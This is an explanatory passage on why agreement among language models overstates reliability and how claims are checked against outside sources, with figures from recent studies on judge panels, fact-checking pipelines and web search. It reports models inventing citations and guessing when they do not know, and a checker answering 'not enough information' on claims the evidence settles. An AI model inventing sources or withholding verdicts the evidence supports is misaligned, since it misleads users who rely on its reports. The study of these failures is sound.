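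All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, it would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other three sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a user needs labelled examples to tell which judge is best.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Judges from different developers were almost as correlated as judges from the same one, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers.

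Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the vote |
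|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| These three, three Gemini models and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three accurate judges come from different companies but often fail on the same items. If each is wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 between their errors means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If their errors were independent, the second judge would be wrong in only 8% of those cases.

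Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but slightly less accurate on RewardBench. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, where the three leading judges were right only 71% of the time, the mixed panel outperformed them, 71.3% to 68.0%. Independence therefore helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why the leading models' errors are so similar. In a small training experiment, they found no sign that preference tuning was the cause.

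### What each overlap figure is a share of

Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B made the same error consistently only 9.6% of the time. This seems to conflict with figures of around 60%, but the percentages are shares of different things:

| Study | Starting group | Share | What happened in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Questions that both models got wrong | 60% | Both chose the same wrong option |
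| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, mathematics | Questions that several models got wrong | 53% | They gave the same wrong answer |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | Errors by one of the three leading judges | About 60% | Another of the three was also wrong |
| Tan and colleagues | Self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-14B | 9.6% | Llama-3.1-70B made the same error in every sample |

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so their figure leaves out every case where the second model would have corrected the first. Tan and colleagues included those cases, and also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample.

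An invented example shows how the figures can fit together. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors and a second model gets 30 of those questions wrong. If the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 18 of the 30, the models match on 60% of the questions both get wrong. But if it gives that answer in every sample on only 9 of the 18, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' measure is 9 out of 100, or 9%.

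The two studies also used different tasks and models. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which allow many wrong answers, while Hossain and colleagues' judges had only two options, so any two judges that were wrong gave the same answer. Llama-3.1-70B also has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B and could probably answer many of the questions that the smaller model got wrong. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and two equally strong recent models could share far more of their errors.

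### When a second model helps

The important figure for self-consistent errors is the share that the second model repeats. The table uses the 800 unanimous answers from the earlier example, of which 720 were right and 80 wrong. The user asks a second model the same questions and flags every answer on which the two models differ. In both columns, the second model disagrees with 70 of the right answers.

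| | Second model repeats 20 errors | Second model repeats 60 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 60 | 20 |
| All answers flagged | 130 | 90 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 46% | 22% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3% | 8% |

Without the second model, 10% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Checking answers against the second model removes most of these errors if it makes different mistakes from the first, but few if it makes similar ones. A user can find out which case applies by running both models on a few hundred questions with known answers. This is much more reliable than judging by which companies made the models.

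The second model must also be accurate enough on the subject. A weak model may disagree with many right answers, and a refusal gives no evidence either way. Tan and colleagues' results favour a larger model from a different series. This fits Chauhan's argument that only an independently trained judge can catch errors that are both consistent and confident. If the first model is among the strongest available, a larger one may not exist, and the results for leading judges suggest that other models of similar strength will share many of its errors.

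When two models contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third model could break the tie, but it may make the same mistake as one of the first two. To find out whether 3691 is prime, for example, a user can divide it by each prime up to 59, which doesn't depend on any model's answer.

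## How a claim is checked against outside sources

External verification means testing a claim against a source other than the model's own output, such as a document, a database or a calculation. Few claims can be checked by direct calculation, as when dividing 3691 by small primes shows whether it is prime. For most, a checker has to find a relevant document and compare the claim with it. Language models often carry out some of these steps, so their errors can still affect the result, but the result also depends on what the source contains.

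### Sources before the answer and checks after it

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. External verification starts from a finished answer and tests its claims. The answer still needs checking even when the documents are good, because the model may misread them, add details from memory or copy something irrelevant.

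Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, checked biographies written by several systems against Wikipedia. They chose only people with a Wikipedia page, so a system that copied from the right page would have scored 100%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, scored 71.5%, while ChatGPT, which answered from memory, scored 58.3%.

A wrong answer earlier in the conversation can also make a model less likely to answer correctly from the documents. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong answers that four open-weight models gave from memory, then asked the same questions again with the wrong answer already in the conversation as a confident reply from the assistant. Without documents, 95.2% of the responses that committed to an answer repeated the wrong one. With passages on the topic that lacked the right answer,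 the figure was 81.8%. Even when the passages contained the right answer, the earlier reply lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 percentage points. This is a good reason to check a claim in a fresh prompt instead of asking the model to reconsider.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. It is, but a model answered that there is normally a fee, and added that the number to call is 119. The researchers recorded only one such answer, so nobody knows how often the model would repeat the error. Suppose it gives the same answer in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, and checking for agreement does not reveal the error.

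The checker first splits the answer into atomic claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. Whole sentences are usually too large. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The ambulance answer contains at least two claims, a false one about the fee and a true one about the number.

Each claim must then make sense without the rest of the answer. "To request an ambulance, call 119" is right for Japan but wrong for the United States, so the checker has to add the country. Niwa and colleagues used a small Llama model to replace pronouns and incomplete names, restore missing times and causes, and add any other context the claim needed. FActScore, Min and colleagues' method, lacks this step. It once produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which is of little use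 as a search query without the actor's name.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, list five requirements for a good split:

- Each claim is about as detailed as the model that will judge it can handle.
- Evidence could show each claim to be true or false.
- Each claim follows from the original sentence, with nothing added.
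- Together, the claims cover everything in the sentence that evidence could test.
- Each claim is clear on its own.

Splitting a text too finely is also a problem, because it produces claims that are easy to support and counts one fact several times. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a text about Longwood House that an earlier method, SAFE, turned into four overlapping claims, one of which was that Longwood House is a place. VERISCORE extracts only claims about a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. When three people compared the two methods' claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

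Some statements lose their meaning when split into separate facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker could confirm that the impeachment happened and that later politicians held this view, but not that the impeachment led them to hold it.

### Finding passages that bear on the claim

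The next step is to write a search query. Song and colleagues used the claim itself as the query. Niwa and colleagues had a model write keywords that were likely to appear in official documents or news reports and would distinguish the subject from others with similar names. For the ambulance claim, the keywords might be "Japan ambulance call charge free".

The wording of a search query can bias the evidence it returns. A search for "Japan ambulance fee" may return pages about hospital bills, which patients do pay, and a careless judge could take these as evidence of an ambulance fee. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) avoided this problem when they checked encyclopedia articles written by language models. They searched only for the subject's name, so nothing in the article could influence which evidence they found. However, a general page about the subject may leave out the detail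 being checked.

The checker also needs a rule for which sources to trust. Niwa and colleagues accepted pages from 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites because an article there might already contain the verdict, which would spoil a test of fact-checkers. Someone who only wants to check a claim has no reason to exclude these sites.

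A search can return far more text than a judge can read, so the checker ranks passages and keeps the best. Two kinds of ranking method are common. Keyword methods such as BM25 score a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, giving rare words extra weight and adjusting for the passage's length. Embedding methods compare meaning instead, ranking passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. They can match "no charge" with "free", but keyword methods are often better for names, codes and exact figures.

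Many systems run both and merge the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage d gets the score

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rᵢ(d))

where rᵢ(d) is its position in list i, and k is a constant, usually 60, that limits the advantage of a single first place. With invented ranks for the ambulance claim, the scores are:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government page on ambulance services | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
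| Page on hospital bills | 2 | 9 | 1/62 + 1/69 = 0.0306 |
| News report on ambulance fees abroad | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303 |

The government page comes first because it ranks well in both lists, although it isn't first in either. The formula uses only positions, so the two methods' scores don't need to be on the same scale.

The amount of text the judge is given also matters. SAFE uses only the short snippets on a search results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* describes a 2025 comparison in which repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that opens the top five pages, splits their full text into chunks and uses BM25 to pick the best five chunks.

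### Judging each claim and combining the verdicts

A person or a language model then compares the claim with the passages and judges it supported if they back it, refuted if they contradict it, and otherwise lacking enough evidence. Niwa and colleagues also gave the judge a date, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. The evidence on the ambulance claim, dated 15 February 2026, included the statement that ambulance users in Japan pay nothing, and the verdict was "refuted".

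A model checking a claim may do better without seeing the rest of the answer. When Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, a claim and the passage needed to check it, the model judged 54% of claims to be supported. When they added the question and the full answer, it judged 93% to be supported, even though the prompt told it to judge only the claim. The verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. A false claim usually fits the answer around it, and a weak judge can treat that fit as evidence that the claim is true.

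Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is supported. In ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues keep simple sentences whole and split only complex ones. The system counts a sentence as refuted if any part is refuted. If no part is refuted but some remain unsettled, it rewrites those parts as new claims and searches again.

Many methods score a whole answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports, but this score can be high even when the most important claim is false. If the ambulance answer contained ten claims and only the one about the fee was false, it would score 90% despite being wrong about what the user asked. Niwa and colleagues therefore labelled each claim by its importance and found that only 25% directly answered the question.

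### FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and two successors

Three methods set the pattern for automatic checking of long answers:

| Method | Source | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Wikipedia | Supported or not supported | Share of claims supported |
| SAFE (2024) | Google Search | Supported or not supported | Precision and recall combined |
| VeriScore (2024) | Google Search | Supported, contradicted or inconclusive | Precision and recall combined |

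FActScore's formula for one answer is

f = S / N

where N is the number of claims and S is the number that the source supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it didn't decline to answer. Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, and do not treat it as truth in general. They acknowledge that the score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less.

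SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, took FActScore's splitting prompt beyond Wikipedia. It rewrites vague references, drops claims that have little to do with the question, and sends five Google queries for each remaining claim. *FactBench* (2024) describes its last step as labelling each claim supported or refuted, with no third option. SAFE also introduced a score that rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims:

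P = S / N, R = min(S / K, 1), F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Suppose K is 30. A short answer with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30, so it scores 0.45. A longer answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.86. FActScore would rank the short answer higher.

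The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues, who use the same formula in VeriScore, set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers on a topic. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower, so full recall is easier to reach. Neither version measures whether the answer includes the facts a reader needs.

Later methods try to reduce the number of searches. *VeriFastScore* (2025) searches once per sentence and has one trained model extract and judge the claims together. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to group related claims, decide whether each group needs a search, and reuse what it finds. They compared the methods on answers that people had already checked claim by claim:

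| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 36% |

The search counts are averages over this test and a second one. The error rates cover only claims that a method worded much as the annotators did, so they leave out mistakes in splitting text into claims.

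EAVer may miss repeated errors because it skips some searches. It searches for a group of claims only if it has medium or low confidence in at least one of them, and judges the other groups from memory. If it shares the misconception about ambulance fees and is confident in it, it will accept the claim without looking anything up. Models that judge entirely from memory often accept unsupported claims. The six that Zheng and colleagues tried accepted between 41% and 97% of them across two tests.

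### Why "not enough evidence" differs from "refuted"

A claim can lack support because it is false, because the search missed the right page, or because nobody has written about it. A verdict of supported or not supported doesn't distinguish these cases. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%, while the other 42% were inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims when they computed VeriScore. This simplified the automatic judge's task, but it means a low score doesn't show whether a model makes false statements or obscure ones.

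A study's conclusion can depend on how it treats claims that the source neither supports nor refutes. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked them against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, its articles supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%, and the evidence was insufficient for 30.5%. Counting every unsupported claim as false would give an error rate of about 32%, while leaving out the unsettled claims would bring it down to about 2%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) leaves out claims labelled "Not known", so statements that nobody can check don't lower a model's score.

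More searching won't always settle whether a claim is true. Niwa and colleagues found too little evidence to judge 29% of their claims, even though annotators had candidate pages to read for all but two of the 1,913.

Sometimes the absence of evidence counts against a claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 13 of them, one sentence in Wikipedia was enough to contradict the claim. Another seven seemed false mainly because Wikipedia should have mentioned them if they were true. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, although neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. This reasoning is fairly safe for an actor's major films, but weak for something an encyclopedia would often omit, such as a donation to charity. Three of the 30 claims had the wrong label, typically because the information was on a different page.

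### Looking up addresses, numbers and records

A program can check whether a cited web address exists by requesting the page, without judging what any passage means. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a request failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy shows that the page once existed and has since disappeared. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

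Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses the systems gave didn't work, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% appeared never to have existed. Systems that write long research reports invented a larger share of their addresses (10.7%) than models that run a simple search (4.8%). Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the archive used to check them is incomplete, and a real page missing from it would be counted as invented, which would raise the estimate.

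They then gave three models a tool that performs the same check. The share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 is probably too low, because the paper also classes 1.8% of the model's final addresses as likely inventions. For 10% to 20% of the addresses, the tool couldn't reach a conclusion, often because the site blocks automated visitors. A working address doesn't show that the page supports the claim. If the ambulance answer had cited a real government page, it would have passed this check even though it was wrong.

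Tracing a number is harder, because the same number can appear in many places. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, together with the files from the agents' experiments. They labelled 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the files didn't support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the files but described something else, such as a different model's result, or a standard deviation instead of a mean. A program that only checked whether each number appeared in the files would have accepted nearly all of the 53 unsupported results.

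Their checker therefore tests whether the number belongs to the result that the paper describes:

1. Find every recorded value that rounds to the reported number.
2. Score how many words each value's label and file name share with the text around the number in the paper.
3. Repeat the scoring for ten decoys, which are false numbers close to the real one.
4. Certify the number if its best score is high enough and beats every decoy.

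In one paper, an encoder's result of 0.1000 matched 24 recorded values. The best match was a configuration setting, but its score was below the threshold, so the checker didn't certify the number. When embeddings replaced the word count, the method certified 21 numbers instead of 57 at similar precision, because labels such as "rel_l2_std" depend on exact characters.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching values for each number and asked it to judge. It recognised almost all the traceable numbers, but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. On 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the two methods compared as follows:

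| Accepted by | Numbers accepted | Actually traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) |
| Both | 52 | 51 (98%) |

Agreement between the two methods is informative because they tend to make different mistakes. Of the 35 numbers that weren't traceable, the checker accepted 6 and Claude accepted 11. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to accept about two of the 35 (35 × 6/35 × 11/35), and they both accepted one. The counts are small, and Claude saw only values that the checker had found, but they show no sign of the strong correlation that Kohli measured between language models acting as judges.

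A number that the checker doesn't certify may still be correct. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so "not certified" is closer to "not enough evidence" than to "refuted". Certification shows only that the paper reports the record correctly; the experiment itself could still have been flawed.

Databases and calculations can settle other claims. To check how many hospitals a city has, a program can count the matching rows in an official register. A hospital's absence from the register refutes its existence only if the register is complete. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) chooses between web search, two searches of scholarly papers and running code, depending on the claim. One line of code would refute ChatGPT's repeated claim that pi is not smaller than 3.2. But a language model usually has to translate the claim into code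 or a database query, and if it makes a mistake, the result will be an exact answer to a different question.

### What a verdict adds to agreement

A method can split an answer into claims and still use no outside evidence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) also split answers into claims, but they score each claim by how strongly the model's other samples entail it, on average. If all ten samples contain the false claim about ambulance fees, that claim gets about the highest possible score. The text of the government page, however, doesn't depend on what the model answers.

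Bayes' rule shows how much this difference is worth. It gives the probability of an error after new evidence from the probability before it and from how often the evidence appears for wrong and right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 800 were unanimous and 80 of those were wrong, so a unanimous answer had a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose that a checker refutes 85% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and that each answer makes one claim. After a verdict of "refuted", the chance of an error is

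P(wrong | refuted) = (0.85 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.085 / 0.130 = 65%

If the checker doesn't refute the claim, the chance is

P(wrong | not refuted) = (0.15 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.015 / 0.870 = 1.7%

For the ambulance claim, a verdict of "refuted" raises the chance of an error from 10% to 65%. The claim could still be true, because true claims are nine times as common as false ones in this group and the checker wrongly refutes a few of them. But the verdict is a good reason to open the government page and read the sentence.

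The same rule shows why an eleventh sample adds so little. By Tan and colleagues' definition, a self-consistent error comes back in every sample drawn, so another sample will probably repeat it. Suppose that the next sample agrees with the first ten 98% of the time when the answer is wrong and 99% of the time when it is right. If it agrees, the chance of an error is

P(wrong | agrees) = (0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.098 / 0.989 = 9.9%

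The effect of a piece of evidence depends on the ratio of its rates for false and true claims. A verdict of "refuted" is 17 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one (0.85/0.05). An agreeing sample is almost equally likely for both (0.98/0.99), so it barely changes the estimated probability that the claim is false. If repeated errors were slightly more stable than right answers, an agreeing sample would slightly raise that probability.

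The calculation can also treat "not enough evidence" as a separate verdict. Suppose that the checker gives this verdict for 10% of false claims and 15% of true ones, and supports the rest. For the 800 unanimous answers, the results are:

| Verdict | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 68 | 36 | 65% |
| Not enough evidence | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| Supported | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

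Here, an answer labeled "not enough evidence" still has close to the original 10% chance of being wrong. Merging this label with "refuted" would flag 220 answers, of which only 35% would be wrong. Merging it with "supported" would produce the 1.7% error rate above and hide a tenfold difference in error rate between the two groups.

This example assumes that the checker refutes 85% of the false claims that the model repeats in every sample. Those may be harder to refute than other false claims, because a misconception that is common in the training text may also be common on the web. If the checker refuted only 40% of them, 47% of the claims it marked as refuted would be false, and so would 6.6% of the claims it didn't.

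## What checking against sources achieves and where it fails

Web search can make a model's claims much better supported, but even strong systems still make many claims that their sources don't back up. Sometimes the search misses the right document, or finds it but the model misreads it or draws the wrong conclusion. Errors in the sources themselves are the hardest to catch.

### The effect of web search on unsupported claims

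Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, measured this effect with 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. In each, the tested model answers an opening question and two follow-ups written by another language model. It must cite a source for every factual claim. To limit the cost, the researchers judged only 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, but all 200 on coding.

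Outside coding, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer and looks for the cited source. It can search up to five times and open full web pages and PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge flags the whole answer if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

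The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
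| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, mostly through large reductions on research and medical questions. In two cases the rate rose, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

These hallucination rates include true claims with wrong citations, and a model without search has to cite from memory. Search may therefore have improved the citations more than the truth of the claims. The models also searched while writing their answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of checking a finished answer.

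Search was better at preventing bad references than at making claims match their sources. On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a failed reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, failed references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported content may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

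The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims, and its labels matched theirs on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content. Errors of that size could shift a rate by several points, but they can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

Many of the remaining mistakes seem to arise when a model combines several documents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three systems in which several model-driven agents search the web and write a long report. They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material it had received. Agents that summarised or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. An agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agents that wrote the final reports made mistakes in 17% to 93%, depending on the system.

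Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, not invented facts. The automatic method matched human annotators' labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences, so small differences between agents mean little. But the gap between summarising one document and combining several is large. A checker should compare a report with the original documents rather than with the agents' notes, which may already contain the error.

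### Why some search scores don't measure the effect of search

Google's FACTS benchmark gives each model one score for answering from memory and another for answering with a search tool. The difference between them is not the effect of search, because the two scores come from different questions. The table gives some results from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*:

| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions | Difference in points |
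|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 29.3 |

Each of the 2,104 closed-book questions asks for one fact found in Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of a chemical. The researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without search. Many of the 1,884 search questions need several facts; one asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The researchers removed from this set every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search.

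That last filter would distort even a test on the same questions. It kept only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed without search, so the model's 60.0% with search would look like a gain of about 60 points. Cheng and colleagues report one comparison on the same questions, using Gemini models of the time. On questions that require two linked facts, accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it.

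The search scores are still a useful measure of the errors that remain. With search, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were each wrong on 12% of the questions they did not decline, and GPT-5 was wrong on 15%.

Some results for newer models are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Data Science Dojo. Tools can include running code as well as searching, so the 4.1-point gain may not come from search alone. Other tests do not use search, including the three tests of factual errors in Claude Mythos Preview that *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes.

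Closed-book tests show that a model can know more than others and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid wrong answers by admitting ignorance. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong answers. Fan and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of search better than these results do, but it covers models from late 2025, and search may help current models by a different amount.

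### Errors made with the evidence in hand

A wrong verdict can come from a failed search or from misjudging good evidence, and overall accuracy doesn't show which. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the two by following the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims based on Wikipedia, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. Human annotators had already labelled each claim and recorded the evidence for their labels. The system's main model was a compressed version of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

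In the first test, the researchers made the evidence easy to find by having the system search small collections that contained only the annotators' evidence. These held about 50 passages for each Wikipedia set and one to ten for each real-world claim. One search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 62 of those with evidence. In 56 of these 62 errors, the model had received the complete evidence. Four of the other six were technical failures, and in the remaining two the system had dropped part of the evidence before the model received it.

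In 33 of the 56 errors, the system answered "not enough information" although the annotators had labelled the claim supported or refuted. The model itself gave this answer in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, the model labelled the claim supported or refuted, but an automatic rule changed the label to "not enough information".

The rules were meant to block verdicts that no passage supports, but they also removed correct ones. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In all five cases of this kind, the model's assessment of the passages implied the right verdict.

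The most harmful rule required a second review of claims that seemed to report someone's words. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One of the blocked verdicts was on a claim about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, which triggered the rule because the program mistook "states" for a verb.

When the model itself did not reach a verdict, it often applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For four claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but the model answered that the passages didn't address the event itself. It also didn't accept a passage calling a film science fiction as proof that the film isn't horror. That is defensible, since a film can be both. Some of the 56 errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as proof.

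Larger models did not remove the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for every claim. The models answered "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of the claims with a clear label. The smallest model had the lowest share, and the largest had 13%. But the researchers didn't check whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of these answers may have been justified.

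### What happens when the evidence is hard to find

Pavlíček and colleagues then had the system check the same claims against full collections: 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. They also tried three more elaborate ways to search. In the first, the model reads the results and can ask for a missing fact. In the second, it writes up to three questions before it searches. In the third, an agent chooses its own searches and decides what to read. The table gives the accuracy of each method:

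| Collection and method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Full, one search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Full, follow-up searches | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Full, questions planned first | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Full, agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On the real-world claims, it was far below the 66% the system could have reached by always answering "refuted".

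On Wikipedia, the system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with evidence in both tests. Almost all of the loss came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. For most of these claims, the small collections held nothing on the subject, so the model abstained. With the full Wikipedia, which has pages on these subjects, the model declared 48 of the 65 claims supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether any of these verdicts were justified, but the pattern suggests that the model often treated a related page as proof.

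Of the 99 real-world claims whose annotators had cited web pages, 60 had at least one cited page missing from the archive. One search returned all the cited pages for only six claims. The evidence also changed from the annotators' short written answers to raw page text, so the 29-point fall doesn't measure only the effect of the collection's size.

None of the elaborate methods recovered the loss. Follow-up searches and planned questions changed accuracy by at most 3 points in either direction, which is within the variation between two runs of the same method. When the researchers repeated the single search, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed and accuracy moved by 2 to 5 points. The agent scored between about 5 points below the single search and 6 points above it, but each set had only about 100 claims, so chance could explain these gaps too. In a more stable setup, follow-up searches raised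 accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was right on 54.2% and the single search on 55.7%, although the agent made almost nine times as many model calls.

These results come from a small model, and a stronger one might plan better searches and judge the evidence more accurately. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to new claims. But the method of tracing errors applies to any checker, because errors caused by missing evidence require better searching, while errors in judging evidence already found require better judgement.

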